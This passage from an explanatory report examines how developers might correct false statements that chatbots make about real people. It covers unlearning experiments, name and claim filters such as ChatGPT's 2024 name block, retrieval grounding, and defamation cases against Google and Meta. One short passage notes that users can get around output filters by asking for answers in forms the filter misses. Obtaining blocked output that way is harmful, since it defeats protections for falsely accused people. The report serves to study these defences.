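For example, with invented figures, if the similarity between the two sentences is 0.95 for the activity and 0.88 for the gradients, it is 0.84 for the updates. Most of the activity reflects what the sentences have in common (a country, a capital, the grammar), and little is specific to France. Sentences that give people's dates of birth are at least as alike, so removing one person's date may well disturb other people's.

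The remedy, CIR, finds the directions that many training texts share and removes them from a and g before calculating the update. It harmed general performance about 30 times less than the best older method. It was tested on hazardous biological and computing knowledge, and it is not yet known whether it can separate one person from another.

In TOFU, too, the damage was greater for knowledge closer to what was removed. As one method removed ten fictional authors, scores fell sharply for the other fictional authors, fell less for real authors, and hardly changed for general facts.

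### How forgotten facts return

Most tests ask about the person by name. The questions in *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) instead describe someone without naming them and ask which of several other facts fits the same person. For example, a question might describe Elon Musk through his Hyperloop proposal, with Neuralink as the right choice.

Three unlearning methods were applied to Qwen3-8B to make it forget Musk. The test used only questions that the original model had answered correctly, and the unlearned models still got 58 to 69 per cent of them right. In about nine cases out of ten, they wrote Musk's name in their reasoning. After unlearning, Llama 3 8B got only 35 to 40 per cent right, but it also failed about half or more of the questions about related people.

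Maharjan and Liu then extended the test to other people. The name reappeared in the reasoning in more than 74 per cent of cases for well-known people but never for little-known ones. The models still chose the right fact about the little-known people 60 to 90 per cent of the time, and a filter that looks for the name would miss these answers. If a model had unlearned Bernklau in this way, it might still repeat the accusation when asked about a German court reporter with a culture blog.

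Facts unlearned in one language can also survive in others. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, trained models to answer questions about 40 invented people almost perfectly in five languages, then made them unlearn some of those people in English only. Llama 2 still gave the exact answer to 36 per cent of the questions about the unlearned people in English, 57 per cent in German and 64 per cent in Chinese, Korean and Russian.

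Qwen2 seemed to do much better because it replied in Chinese to nearly every question, whatever the language. The scoring program compared these replies with the expected English or German words, found no match and recorded the facts as forgotten, which gave the model a score of zero in every language except Chinese. When asked in Chinese, it still gave 64 per cent of the facts. Anyone checking a deletion therefore has to read the answers rather than rely on a count of matching words.

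CAE has the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. On Llama 3 8B, its remaining score was 0.09 for simple questions, 0.23 for questions across languages and 0.30 for reversed questions, which give the fact and ask for the person.

Even a deletion that passes all these tests may not last. Sondej and Yang cite several studies in which further training, in one case on entirely different facts, brought "unlearned" facts back. They argue that much unlearning damages general representations but leaves the specific fact in place, so any training that repairs the damage makes the fact available again. In their own experiments, what a method removed before it measurably harmed the model stayed removed, but most of what it removed after that could come back. A developer that fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose could therefore undo a deletion by accident.

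Compression can do the same. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and the rounding can cancel the small changes that unlearning made. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, a 2026 paper, includes compression among its tests for this reason. Developers should therefore check a deletion on the version of the model that people use.

### Removing one fact and keeping the rest

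Most people who complain about a false statement do not want the model to forget them entirely. Schrems objected to a date, and Bernklau presumably wants the model to retain the facts about his career. Researchers call removing only some of the facts about a person partial or instance-level unlearning, which TOFU does not test.

FAME, a test by Savelli and colleagues, covers 1,000 invented actors in five languages, with 20 facts about each. In one version the model must forget whole people, and in another it must forget some facts about a person and keep others. In the second version, answers by a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B initially scored 47.6 for overlap with the facts to be forgotten. A model retrained without those facts scored 29.6 rather than zero, because even a wrong answer shares words with the right one, such as the actor's name. Gradient difference lowered the original model's score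 to 39.2, a little less than half of the way to the retrained model's, without harming its answers about the facts to be kept.

Khan and colleagues tried to improve on this by also targeting related training examples. Suppose a model must forget that Acme Corp plans to buy BetaAI for 850 million dollars. If another training text puts Acme's largest investment of the year at about 850 million, the model can still produce the figure. Their program, GraphSU, links training examples that share names, values or meaning, and trains the model to forget the examples linked to the target as well, but less strongly. When only part of an answer must be forgotten, it also marks the words to forget and trains the model to keep the rest.

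They then asked about the forgotten facts using rewordings, aliases and related questions. When complete answers were to be deleted from Llama 3.2 3B, GraphSU reduced the share of questions that revealed the fact from 94 to 13 per cent. With partial deletion, the share was still 87 per cent, and 82 per cent for the older GPT-2 Medium. No method they compared did better on TOFU. The sensitive fact and the harmless one are in the same sentence, so suppressing one while keeping the other means changing the same weights in opposite directions. Khan and colleagues add that partial deletion makes sense only if the two facts can be clearly separated. The sentence "Bernklau reported on the trial of a man convicted of child abuse" is true of him, but it also contains everything needed to form the false statement.

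### Forgetting is not correcting

Even if all these problems were solved and OpenAI could produce exactly the model it would have had without any data about a person, that model might still make false statements about them. FAME's reference models were trained without data about the people in the forget set. When asked when the invented actress Monica Hughes was born, the reference model gave 26 July 1984, but the correct date was 21 March 1987. It also gave a complete but incorrect Berlin address, with house number and postcode, for Siegrun Hettner-Ritter.

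Savelli and colleagues count these answers as correct behaviour. They are correct for unlearning, which aims to match a model that lacks the data, because such a model guesses. But they are a failure for someone who wants a false statement corrected. If Schrems's wrong date came from a web page, deleting that page and the others that mention his birthday would lead the model to invent a date instead of repeating the wrong one, and an invented date may be harder to deal with.

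The reference models in FAME probably guess more than a commercial chatbot would. They were fine-tuned on questions about actors followed by confident answers, so they learned to answer that way. Cong and colleagues note more generally that both EASE and retrained models may produce unsupported statements when the requested information is missing.

Approximate methods have the same effect. After Han and colleagues used older editing methods to remove Jackie Chan from a model, they asked what nickname he got as a construction worker in Australia. The correct answer is "Jackie", but the answers from three edited models were "The Gasman", "The Smiling Assassin" and "The Bodyguard". *Confess What You Know* (2026) compares several unlearned models' answers to a question about a fictional author from the LGBTQ+ community. Some answers repeated the fact, one gave a made-up attribute instead, and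 only one expressed uncertainty.

Deleting training data would not address the cause of the false murder accusation against Holmen, since probably no page contained it. Removing the true pages about him might help indirectly, by making his name so unfamiliar that the model declines to answer. It might equally lead the model to make up the few details it had been getting right.

### Teaching the model to decline

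A developer can train the model to decline to answer instead of matching the reference model's guess. According to *LLM Ghostbusters*, a 2026 paper on invented software package names, aggressive unlearning makes a model less useful, while cautious unlearning leaves it filling the gap with new fabrications. Training the model to refuse can avoid both problems. CAE uses this approach for people, and when asked about the nickname, the model replied that it could find no information. In FAME, the model trained to say "I don't know" replied that it was "not well-versed in that subject" when asked for Hughes's date of birth.

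This is the best result that unlearning offers someone like Holmen, but it has several drawbacks. One is that the model may learn to decline only when asked a question. When Han and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to decline, its score on direct questions about the person fell from 76.4 to 13.4. On sentences with a blank to fill in, it fell only from 85.9 to 72.7, so people could still get the information by phrasing the request differently. The model also began to decline questions on other subjects, and its score on questions about related facts fell from 85.3 to 45.6.

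Declining can also be the wrong answer. According to Cong and colleagues, it matches the goal of unlearning only where a model without the data would itself decline. They show how large the mismatch must be. Let ρ be the probability that the retrained model gives to a set of answers, and let α be the most that the developer still allows after suppressing them. If α is smaller than ρ, then

distance between the two models ≥ ρ − α

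where the distance is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of answers. Suppose one John Smith complains and the developer suppresses every answer that connects the name with crime. A namesake is a well-known crime reporter, so a model without the complainant's data would still give such answers 30 per cent of the time. If the developer allows 5 per cent, the model is off by at least 25 percentage points, all of it at the reporter's expense. Suppressing only the exact accusation avoids this, but then a reworded accusation can get through.

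Savelli and colleagues call a refusal a telltale sign that the model encountered the person in training. They measured this with a test meant to detect whether given data were in the training set, where a score of 0.5 is chance. The original 3-billion-weight model scored 0.90, the one trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.87, and the retrained one scored 0.51. If a chatbot guesses about most strangers but refuses to answer about one, a user may conclude that there is something to hide.

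## Blocking names and statements in the output

An output filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can keep producing the false statement about Holmen or Bernklau as often as before. The filter only has to recognise the statement before the user sees it, and how hard that is depends on what the filter looks for.

### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter compares the answer with a list of names and stops the answer if one of them appears, regardless of the statement it appears in. If "David Mayer" is on the list, the filter stops a murder accusation, a theatre review or a class register containing that name.

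A classifier, usually a small model, gives each whole sentence a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain the false claim. The developer trains it on sentences that people have labelled and sets a threshold above which the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more false claims but also stops more harmless sentences. True and false sentences are hard to separate when they share most of their words, as with the false "Bernklau abused children" and the true "Bernklau reported on a man who abused children".

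A developer can also have a second language model check the answer against a list of claims that earlier complaints have shown to be false. It is harder for the model to decide whether a statement is true when nobody has complained about it yet, but only that kind of check could stop a fabrication the first time it appears.

A lawsuit illustrates the harder task. Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot, Meta AI, had linked him to the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to his complaint in *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), he was at home in Tennessee that day, and two other chatbots rejected the accusation when users asked about it. ChatGPT cited court records, news reports and a database of more than 1,500 riot defendants, and found no evidence against him. It could also find Starbuck's public denial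 and identify Meta AI as the source of the error. A chatbot would find much less about an unknown person.

A judge that relies only on its own weights may make the same error. ChatGPT invented a claim of sexual harassment against Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. Turley (2023) reports in *Defamed by ChatGPT* that Microsoft's Bing then repeated the claim. Bing ran on GPT-4, another OpenAI model.

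### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It broke off with the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the conversation. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for Turley and for Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed three more names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood is an Australian mayor. According to Mind Matters, the best-known David Faber is a reporter at the business channel CNBC, and Scorza is on the board of Italy's data protection authority. Users could then only ask ChatGPT to regenerate the answer, and Entrepreneur found that this led to the same error.

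The filter evidently checked the answer as well as the question. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), Zittrain's research centre, quotes him as saying that the chatbot failed on any question "for which my name is the answer". The filter also looked for an exact string of letters. According to ZME Science, ChatGPT would discuss the adventurer David Mayer de Rothschild under the name "David de Rothschild" but crashed when it began to write "David Mayer".

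The block covered only ChatGPT. Ars Technica found that the names did not trigger it in OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build its models into their own products, or in its test site for developers. An app built on the same model could therefore still name Turley and repeat the accusation against him.

Hood's case shows the reason for a block most clearly. ChatGPT had generated false statements that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days. In April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica suggests that this may have been the origin of the name filter. *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, on the technology blog Techdirt, reports that a reader pointed out about a month after Hood's threat that ChatGPT broke on his name. Users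 found that OpenAI had blocked every statement that named him, not just the false ones it had agreed to filter.

Turley's name probably got onto the list in a similar way. ChatGPT had placed the harassment on a 2018 student trip to Alaska, while he was teaching at Georgetown University, and had cited a *Washington Post* article. There was no trip and no article, and Turley has never taught at Georgetown. He told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Scorza had explained on X how people can use the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data about them deleted.

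The other cases are less clear. Neither Zittrain nor Techdirt could explain why Zittrain's name was on the list, and nobody seems to know why Faber's was. Ars Technica attributes the list to complaints about false statements, while Techdirt regards most such explanations as speculation. Hood's case supports Ars Technica's view, but OpenAI did not answer the site's questions. Complaints alone also do not explain who was on the list, since Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, was not on it.

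OpenAI had lifted the block on David Mayer by 2 December 2024. It told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The other names still triggered the error, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. The latest dated test of Turley's name appears to be from April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT who he was and repeatedly got the same error message. It is unclear whether his name still stops ChatGPT in 2026, but OpenAI still blocks information about people through the blocklist it described to the Canadian regulators.

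### What a name block hides

OpenAI told Schrems that it could not hide his date of birth alone. According to noyb's complaint, it also objected that blocking a public figure would limit the public's right to be informed. The objection is reasonable, because a reader who asks about European privacy law should be able to learn who Schrems is, and a wrong date of birth does much less harm than removing him from the answer.

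But OpenAI was already doing this to other public figures. Turley (2024) wrote in December, in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, that his name had triggered the error for more than a year, so the block was in force when noyb filed its complaint that April. He objected that OpenAI had erased him instead of the false accusation. Nobody had asked him whether he preferred being erased to being falsely accused.

The objection is weaker for Holmen, because the public has little need to learn about him from ChatGPT. A name block might suit him, but it would also affect anyone else with his name. David Mayer is a much more common name, and Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that one user changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, and the chatbot then refused to acknowledge it.

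One David Mayer, a theatre historian at the University of Manchester, had already had a similar problem with his name. A Chechen militant on a terrorism watch list had used it, and Turley recounts that the historian then faced restrictions on his travel and communications. The historian died in 2023, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT's block was connected to him.

A block can also suppress corrections. Ars Technica expected that ChatGPT would not be able to answer questions about the site's article on the blocked names, because the article contains them. For the same reason, someone could put a blocked name on a website to keep ChatGPT from processing the page.

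A name block doesn't always stop the false claim either. Starbuck first complained to Meta in August 2024. According to *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta's lawyer said later that month that the company had improved Meta AI's answers about him, but Meta AI was still repeating the accusation in December. By April 2025, it answered written questions about him with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now."

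That month, Starbuck asked who had got IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply to change their diversity policies. Meta AI named him, and in its next answer it linked him to the riot again. Meta's block therefore seems to have checked the question for his full name but not the answer. It also did not cover the voice feature, which added that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and had promoted Holocaust denial. The complaint gives only Starbuck's side, but Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, publicly apologised and admitted that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem" (quoted in Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*).

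Starbuck also objected to the refusal itself, because users would wonder what he had done to get his name banned.

### Recognising a claim in any wording

A filter that blocks specific claims would avoid most of this harm. For Schrems, it would block the wrong date of birth in every form and allow everything else. If an answer gave only his age, the filter would need to calculate whether the age was wrong on the day of the question. It would also have to allow the same date when it is another person's birthday or the date of a court ruling.

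Hood's case is harder because the true account of his life also involves bribery. A classifier that reacts to his name near the word "bribery" would also block the true statement that he exposed it. Denials cause the same problem. ChatGPT's accurate answer about Starbuck contained his name, the riot and the accusation because it explained that the accusation was false. A filter has to determine who did what, and whether the sentence asserts or denies it. Modern language models are fairly good at this, which is a reason to use one instead of a simpler classifier.

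A claim can also extend over several sentences. An answer might state that Hood worked for a company, that the company's managers paid bribes, and that "he" served time. A filter that checks one sentence at a time may let all three through. A filter that checks the whole answer has to wait until the model has finished, but chatbots usually show text as they generate it. The developer must either make users wait or cut off an answer they have already begun to read.

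A filter for the murder story about Holmen would not stop a different fabrication. Because he is a private man with no connection to crime, the developer could instead block every sentence that attributes a crime to him, which would also catch false crime stories the model has not yet produced. This would work for Bernklau or Hood only if the filter could reliably tell whether a sentence accuses them of a crime, because true sentences about them also mention crimes.

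Users can get around most filters by asking for the answer in a form the filter does not detect. This is a serious weakness in a filter meant to keep dangerous information from people who want it, but it matters less here, because someone who deliberately extracts a false story about Holmen presumably already knows it is false. The greater risk for him is an employer or neighbour who asks an ordinary question and believes the answer.

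### Which person a name refers to

Even a filter that understands a claim perfectly must work out which person it is about. Researchers call this task entity linking. A program has to match a name in a text to the right entry in a reference list such as Wikipedia, or recognise that none exists.

In *Namesakes*, Vasilyev, Altun and colleagues (2021) built a dataset to test this on difficult names. They chose 4,148 Wikipedia articles about people, places and organisations with shared or similar names. The names in 4,132 of these articles shared at least one word of four or more letters with another name in the set. The name of John William Smith, a legal writer, overlapped with 1,241 others. Wikipedia has more than 20 entries for "Michael Jackson".

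Six people then read the articles and marked whether each name similar to the subject's referred to that person. In 7,417 of 28,843 cases, or about 26 per cent, the name referred to someone or something else, often a relative.

News reports were even harder. Vasilyev and colleagues collected 1,000 news texts, each with one ambiguous name, and gave the readers three to ten Wikipedia articles to choose from. In 724 texts, the name referred to none of the 4,148 subjects. In about 44 per cent of those texts, the name was spelled exactly like one an article used for its subject, so exact matching would have produced a wrong link.

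The researchers selected names for their ambiguity and included places and organisations, so these figures do not show how ambiguous ordinary names are. A name like Arve Hjalmar Holmen would cause far less confusion. But the 724 texts resemble the case of a private person, who has no Wikipedia entry for a program to link the name to. To filter claims about such a person, a developer would have to create an entry with details such as town, employer and approximate age, and compare each answer with it.

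That works if the answer contains such details and gets them right. Suppose a dentist called John Smith complains that a chatbot confuses him with a convicted fraudster of the same name. If the answer reads "John Smith, a dentist, was convicted of fraud", a filter can match it to the complainant and block it. If it reads only "John Smith was convicted of fraud", blocking it protects the dentist but also hides an accurate statement about the fraudster. The filter should also check the user's question, which may show which man is meant, for example if the user asked about a dentist.

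### How often a filter stops the wrong answer

False claims about a person may be rare among all the answers that mention the name, so even an accurate filter can stop mostly harmless answers. If 1,000 answers contain a person's name and one of them makes the false claim, blocking the name stops 999 answers unnecessarily.

Now take a classifier that catches 95 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other answers. On average, it stops

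0.95 × 1 + 0.02 × 999 ≈ 0.95 + 19.98 ≈ 21 answers

Only 0.95 of these 21 stopped answers, or about 4.5 per cent, contain the false claim, and the rest are harmless. The classifier is still far more selective than the name block, because it lets about 979 answers through.

More generally, let q be the share of answers that contain the false claim, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and w the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. The share of stopped answers that do contain the claim, called the precision, is then

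precision = cq / (cq + w(1 − q))

With the same classifier, the precision depends heavily on how often the model makes the claim:

| False claims per 1,000 answers | Answers stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 29 | 32% |
| 100 | 113 | 84% |
| 500 | 485 | 98% |

A claim filter therefore works best on an error that a model repeats often, as Meta AI apparently did with the accusation against Starbuck. If a claim appears in only one answer out of 1,000, about half of the answers the filter blocks will be harmless even if its classifier wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 1,050.

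Developers can improve on this by combining filters. A name match can first pick out the 1,000 answers, the classifier can reduce them to 21, and a second language model can check those. If the second model also catches 95 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless answers it receives, about two answers are blocked, nearly half of them correctly. This assumes that the classifier and the second model make errors independently. In practice, the second model may well misclassify the same sentences as the classifier.

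The harm from a wrong stop also depends on what happens next. In 2024, ChatGPT ended the conversation. A system could instead discard the answer and have the model write another. If the claim appears only once in 1,000 answers, the new answer will almost certainly not contain it. Low precision is then a minor problem, because the 20 users whose harmless answers the filter stopped only wait a little longer. Regenerating helps less with a claim that appears in half of all answers, because the second attempt will contain it half the time.

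The claims that the filter misses are more serious for the person concerned. If a million answers contain 1,000 false accusations of murder, a classifier that catches 95 per cent of them lets 50 through, which is still a lot.

### The case for filters

Filters are nonetheless the most practical of the measures that leave the model unchanged, and in some ways they are better than changing the weights. Comparing an answer with a list of names takes almost no computation, and running a small classifier takes little. A second language model takes more, but it only needs to read the answers that the simpler filters pass on. A developer can also add an entry as soon as it verifies a complaint, without training anything.

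A mistaken block is easy to reverse. OpenAI lifted the block on the name David Mayer within a week of the first posts about it, and doing so did not change what the model could write about anyone else. Undoing a change to the weights can mean restoring an earlier version of the model, and the change may have made other answers worse before anyone noticed.

A filter also checks only the output text, so it can stop a false statement whether it is a repeated error, a conflation or a fabrication, and whether it came from the model's weights or a web page. The filter can outlast the model too, as the block on Turley's name outlasted GPT-3.5.

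Techdirt argues that blocking names is not a sustainable response to legal threats. Few users noticed ChatGPT's list of six names for a year and a half, but a list of 100,000 would make it break off constantly, since many of the names would each be shared by thousands of people. A list of blocked claims can grow much longer without this effect, because each entry stops only the answers that make that claim.

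A filter protects people only where the company has installed it. OpenAI's name block did not cover its programming interface, and Meta's did not cover the voice feature. Other people have also downloaded Llama, the model behind Meta AI, and run their own copies, which the filters on Meta AI do not affect.

To block a claim, the company also has to keep a record of it. A blocklist is an ordinary database in which staff can find, change or delete one person's entry. Holmen's entry would have to link his name to the murder of his sons, so OpenAI would need to store that false accusation securely for as long as it uses the filter.

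## Answering from retrieved documents

In retrieval grounding, the system fetches documents when someone asks a question and has the model answer from them. This changes what the model receives, whereas a filter acts on an answer the model has already written. ChatGPT uses retrieval grounding when it searches the web, and Google's search engine uses it in AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with the links.

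### From a question to a cited answer

Some chatbots search for nearly every question, while others let the model decide whether to search. Before a search, the model usually turns the question into search terms. If someone asks who Max Schrems is and then how old he is, the model has to replace "he" with the name, since a search for "how old is he" would find nothing useful.

The search runs on an index that a program has built in advance. An index of words works like the one at the back of a book and lists the pages that contain each word. Many systems also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a passage is about. If q is the embedding of the search terms and d that of a passage, the program calculates

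similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction. With embeddings, a search for "date of birth" can find a passage that contains only the word "birthday". It can also find a passage about another Austrian lawyer, because passages about different people can be similar in meaning.

A ranking program then orders the results, often using a second model to compare the best few dozen with the question. Software numbers the top passages and copies them into the language model's input. It also adds an instruction, for example to answer only from these passages and to tell the user if they do not contain the answer.

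The model then continues this text. If the second passage gives a date of birth after Schrems's name, the model becomes far more likely to output that date.

The last step is to add citations. In one common design, the model writes the number of a passage after each sentence, and software turns the number into a link. In another, a separate program looks for the passage that best matches each finished sentence. A model can also generate the web address itself, but then the address may not exist.

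### What becomes easier to correct

A retrieved document has an address, an owner and a fixed wording. If ChatGPT gives a wrong date for Schrems after a web search, and OpenAI has kept a record of the retrieved passages, its staff can check them for the error. If a passage contains the wrong date, OpenAI can stop using that page, or the page's owner can correct it. If none does, the error came from the model, and nobody can narrow down its source within the weights in the same way.

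One page can also correct the answers to many differently worded questions, because the system may retrieve it whether a user asks about Schrems's birthday, age or biography. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of editing methods, putting the right fact into the prompt was the only approach that clearly helped with reworded questions.

How much a search helps depends on how often it happens and what it finds. Let s be the share of questions that lead to a search and r the share of searches that find a page with the right date. Let f₀ be the share of wrong answers without a search, f₁ the share when the model receives the right page, and f₂ the share when the search misses that page. Then

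share of wrong answers = (1 − s)f₀ + s[r f₁ + (1 − r)f₂]

As an invented example, suppose the model gives a wrong date 50 per cent of the time when it has no page with the right one (f₀ = f₂ = 0.5) and 2 per cent of the time when it does (f₁ = 0.02). If 90 per cent of questions lead to a search and 95 per cent of searches find the page, wrong answers fall from 50 to about 9 per cent. More than half of the remaining errors come from the 10 per cent of questions that don't lead to a search. If the system searched every time, 4.4 per cent of answers would be wrong. OpenAI makes a search more likely when a question is about a person who has complained, which is therefore sensible.

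Correcting a page affects only the answers that draw on it. Excluding the whole page is less precise, because a long article with one wrong date may also be the best source on Schrems's court cases. A corrected page can remain useful as models are replaced, but the correction reaches users only after the search engine updates its stored copy, and another page with the old error may later rank higher.

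If Schrems has kept his birthday off the web, the system can't retrieve a page with the correct date. It can then follow its instruction and reply that the documents give no date, which is the kind of answer noyb wanted.

Much of what a search for Holmen's name finds today is probably news about his complaint, so an accurate summary would say that he was falsely accused of murder. This is much better than the original answer, but it keeps his name next to the accusation, and a summary that left out the word "falsely" would repeat it.

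### How a grounded answer goes wrong

A search for a name returns pages containing that name, whoever they are about. If someone asks about John Smith the dentist but the search terms leave out "dentist", the first few results may well all be about a fraudster with the same name.

Search terms that contain an accusation make this worse. Suppose someone searches for a company's name and the word "scam". A page about that company might score 0.9 for the name and 0.1 for "scam", while a page about a swindler with a similar name scores 0.7 and 0.9. If both parts count equally, the swindler's page ranks higher, by 1.6 to 1.0, because it matches the search terms better overall, even though it is about someone else.

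Even if the search finds the right pages, the model may receive passages about two people as one continuous text and attribute one person's acts to the other. Copilot may have done this with Bernklau's articles.

The model can also contradict a passage it has received, because its weights influence every token. As a rough simplification, treat the odds of the right date against the wrong one as a product:

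odds in the answer = odds from the weights × effect of the passage

Suppose a model's weights alone make a wrong date 50 times as probable as the right one, and a retrieved passage multiplies the right date's odds by 200. The odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of the right date, so one answer in five is still wrong. If the wrong date starts out only twice as probable, the odds become 100 to 1. An error that thousands of pages repeated in training should therefore be harder to override than a guess. Errors about private people should be easier to override, because a model has usually learned very little about them.

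Researchers can measure how readily a model follows documents by asking it a question without any, then supplying a passage with a different answer and counting how often the model switches. A model that follows every passage also repeats any errors in those passages, so training it to rely more on documents helps Schrems only if the documents about him are right.

A citation can be wrong even when the sentence it is attached to is true, because nothing in the model's calculation guarantees that the cited page supports the sentence, or even exists. Robby Starbuck has also sued Google, alleging that its AI cited web addresses of invented news articles, including one about a murder accusation, according to Mediaite's *Lawsuit Accuses Google’s AI of Fabricating News Articles That Never Existed*. In an opinion published by Delaware Courts, the court refused to dismiss his suit but expressly made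 no finding on whether the allegations are true. In Minnesota, the solar panel installer LTL LED sued Google over an AI Overview and disputes what the linked sites contained, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

### Two publishers and a scam

A German court has compared an AI Overview with its sources. The overview appeared in a Google search on 20 January 2026 for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, and the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam). Google's autocomplete suggested that word to anyone who typed the shop's name.

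The overview began with "Yes". It described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices and linked it to other firms. It added that customers fell into subscription traps, had to pay twice, and could hardly reach anyone by phone. The same search on 26 January gave a different text, which also began with "Yes" but added the accusation that customers received bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many could not remember. Both texts cited a law firm's article warning about another business.

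The publishing house and its subsidiary GeraMond sent Google a warning letter on 2 February. Google replied by email the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the publishers filled in. On 10 February, the search produced a text that they described as similar in the main points, and on 24 February Google asked them for more information. Later, the overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

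By then the publishers had gone to court. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026) granted most of the injunction they had asked for. The court prohibited eight statements about the publishing house and seven about GeraMond, with a penalty of up to 250,000 euros for each breach.

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, as a search engine does. Under German law, a search engine is liable for the pages it links to only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. Google also pointed to negative reviews of the publisher on several websites. The court rejected the comparison with search results for two main reasons (Munich Regional Court I, 2026, English translation).

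The court held that Google had made new statements of its own, for two reasons. The overview reworded and reordered the material, with an introduction, a list of typical features of the scam and advice on what to do. More important to the court, none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms, and the law firm's article, which Google showed as the first source, did not mention the publishers. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers would have little protection, because they could not sue the owners of the linked pages for statements that those pages did not contain.

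Google replied that users could follow the links and would know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and compared the overview to a headline, which a publisher is responsible for even if the article corrects it. The court added that a summary would be of little use if nobody could rely on it without reading every link.

Many of the court's factual findings are provisional, because this was a fast procedure in which the parties only have to show that their facts are credible. The publishers denied any link to the other firms and supported this with an affidavit from the German publishers' and booksellers' association, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it. For several other accusations, such as the claim that the publisher did not answer its phone, the court put the burden of proof on Google because the statements were so damaging. Google could not prove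 them, so the court treated them as untrue without establishing, for example, that the publisher always answered its phone.

Munich Regional Court I also considered whether the new, better overviews had settled the matter. Google argued that machine learning had revised the text and that the old version was no longer available. But the court found that, even on Google's own account of its algorithms, nobody could reliably rule out the old version's return. Google also had not signed a promise to pay a penalty if it came back.

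The publishers lost on two statements. The first was that they worked with a debt collection agency, which the court did not consider damaging enough to shift the burden of proof. The second was that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. The court found that neither overview contained this statement. Yet the first overview, which the judgment reproduces as an image, ends by warning of a "known scheme" that does both, in nearly the same words. Perhaps the three judges, who had five weeks, read that sentence as a description of the scheme and not of the publisher. This suggests that comparing a claim with a text is not always easy.

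Google said it would appeal the ruling, which was not yet final when the broadcaster DW published *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno) reports that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have also accepted that a company can be liable for what its AI generates. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the question for all of these courts.

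### What carries over to a person

The plaintiffs were companies, and the GDPR protects only natural persons. LG München I therefore applied German civil law, under which a company can defend its reputation. German courts developed that right by extending the one individuals already had, so the central argument should apply at least as well to a person. If an overview accuses Bernklau of a crime and the linked pages name him only as the reporter, the accusation is also a new statement.

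The rule on proof would also help individuals. The court took it from criminal defamation law, which requires someone who spreads a damaging claim about another person to show that it is true. Under this rule, Holmen would not need an affidavit to show that he had not killed anyone.

However, a court would have to consider the GDPR before it could reach the same result, because EU law generally takes precedence over national law. Google had objected that the publishers could not use the GDPR's right to erasure, and it could not raise that objection against Holmen. But a GDPR case depends on other questions that the Munich court did not have to answer, such as who controls the processing of the data.

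Verlagshaus24 is an unusual name, so hardly anyone could doubt which business the overview meant, but a man called John Smith would first have to show that a text about "John Smith" was about him. Google still disputed this, arguing that the overview did not properly name the publishing house and gave the subsidiary's name only in brackets. The court found both companies identifiable.

### A life sentence "according to Wikipedia"

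James Keene's dispute with Google in the United States has lasted much longer. Keene describes himself as an author, television producer and former FBI operative, and the Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatises his story. The allegations below come from his amended complaint, filed in a federal court in Illinois on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) quotes from it at length.

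Between 24 and 30 May 2025, according to the complaint, Google's AI Overviews described Keene as a prisoner serving life without parole "for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". A later version specified the murders of three women. The Wikipedia article contained no such statement, according to the complaint. In *Black Bird*, Keene goes into a prison to befriend a suspected serial killer, so many pages about him also describe the other man's crimes. The most likely explanation is therefore that AI Overviews attributed those crimes to Keene, though no court has examined the cause.

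Keene says that he complained on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI. According to the complaint, an overview on 15 June 2026 stated that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. The complaint also alleges that overviews described him as a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" on 27 September, and that one on 28 September reported a ten-year sentence from 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. Keene denies that he ever sold guns, faced a weapons charge or was a kingpin.

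If these dates are right, the false life sentence had reappeared, or was still appearing, more than a year after Keene's first complaint. The September statements contain a different kind of error. They no longer include a murderer's sentence but exaggerate or distort a criminal past, so a correction aimed at the words "life sentence" would not have affected them.

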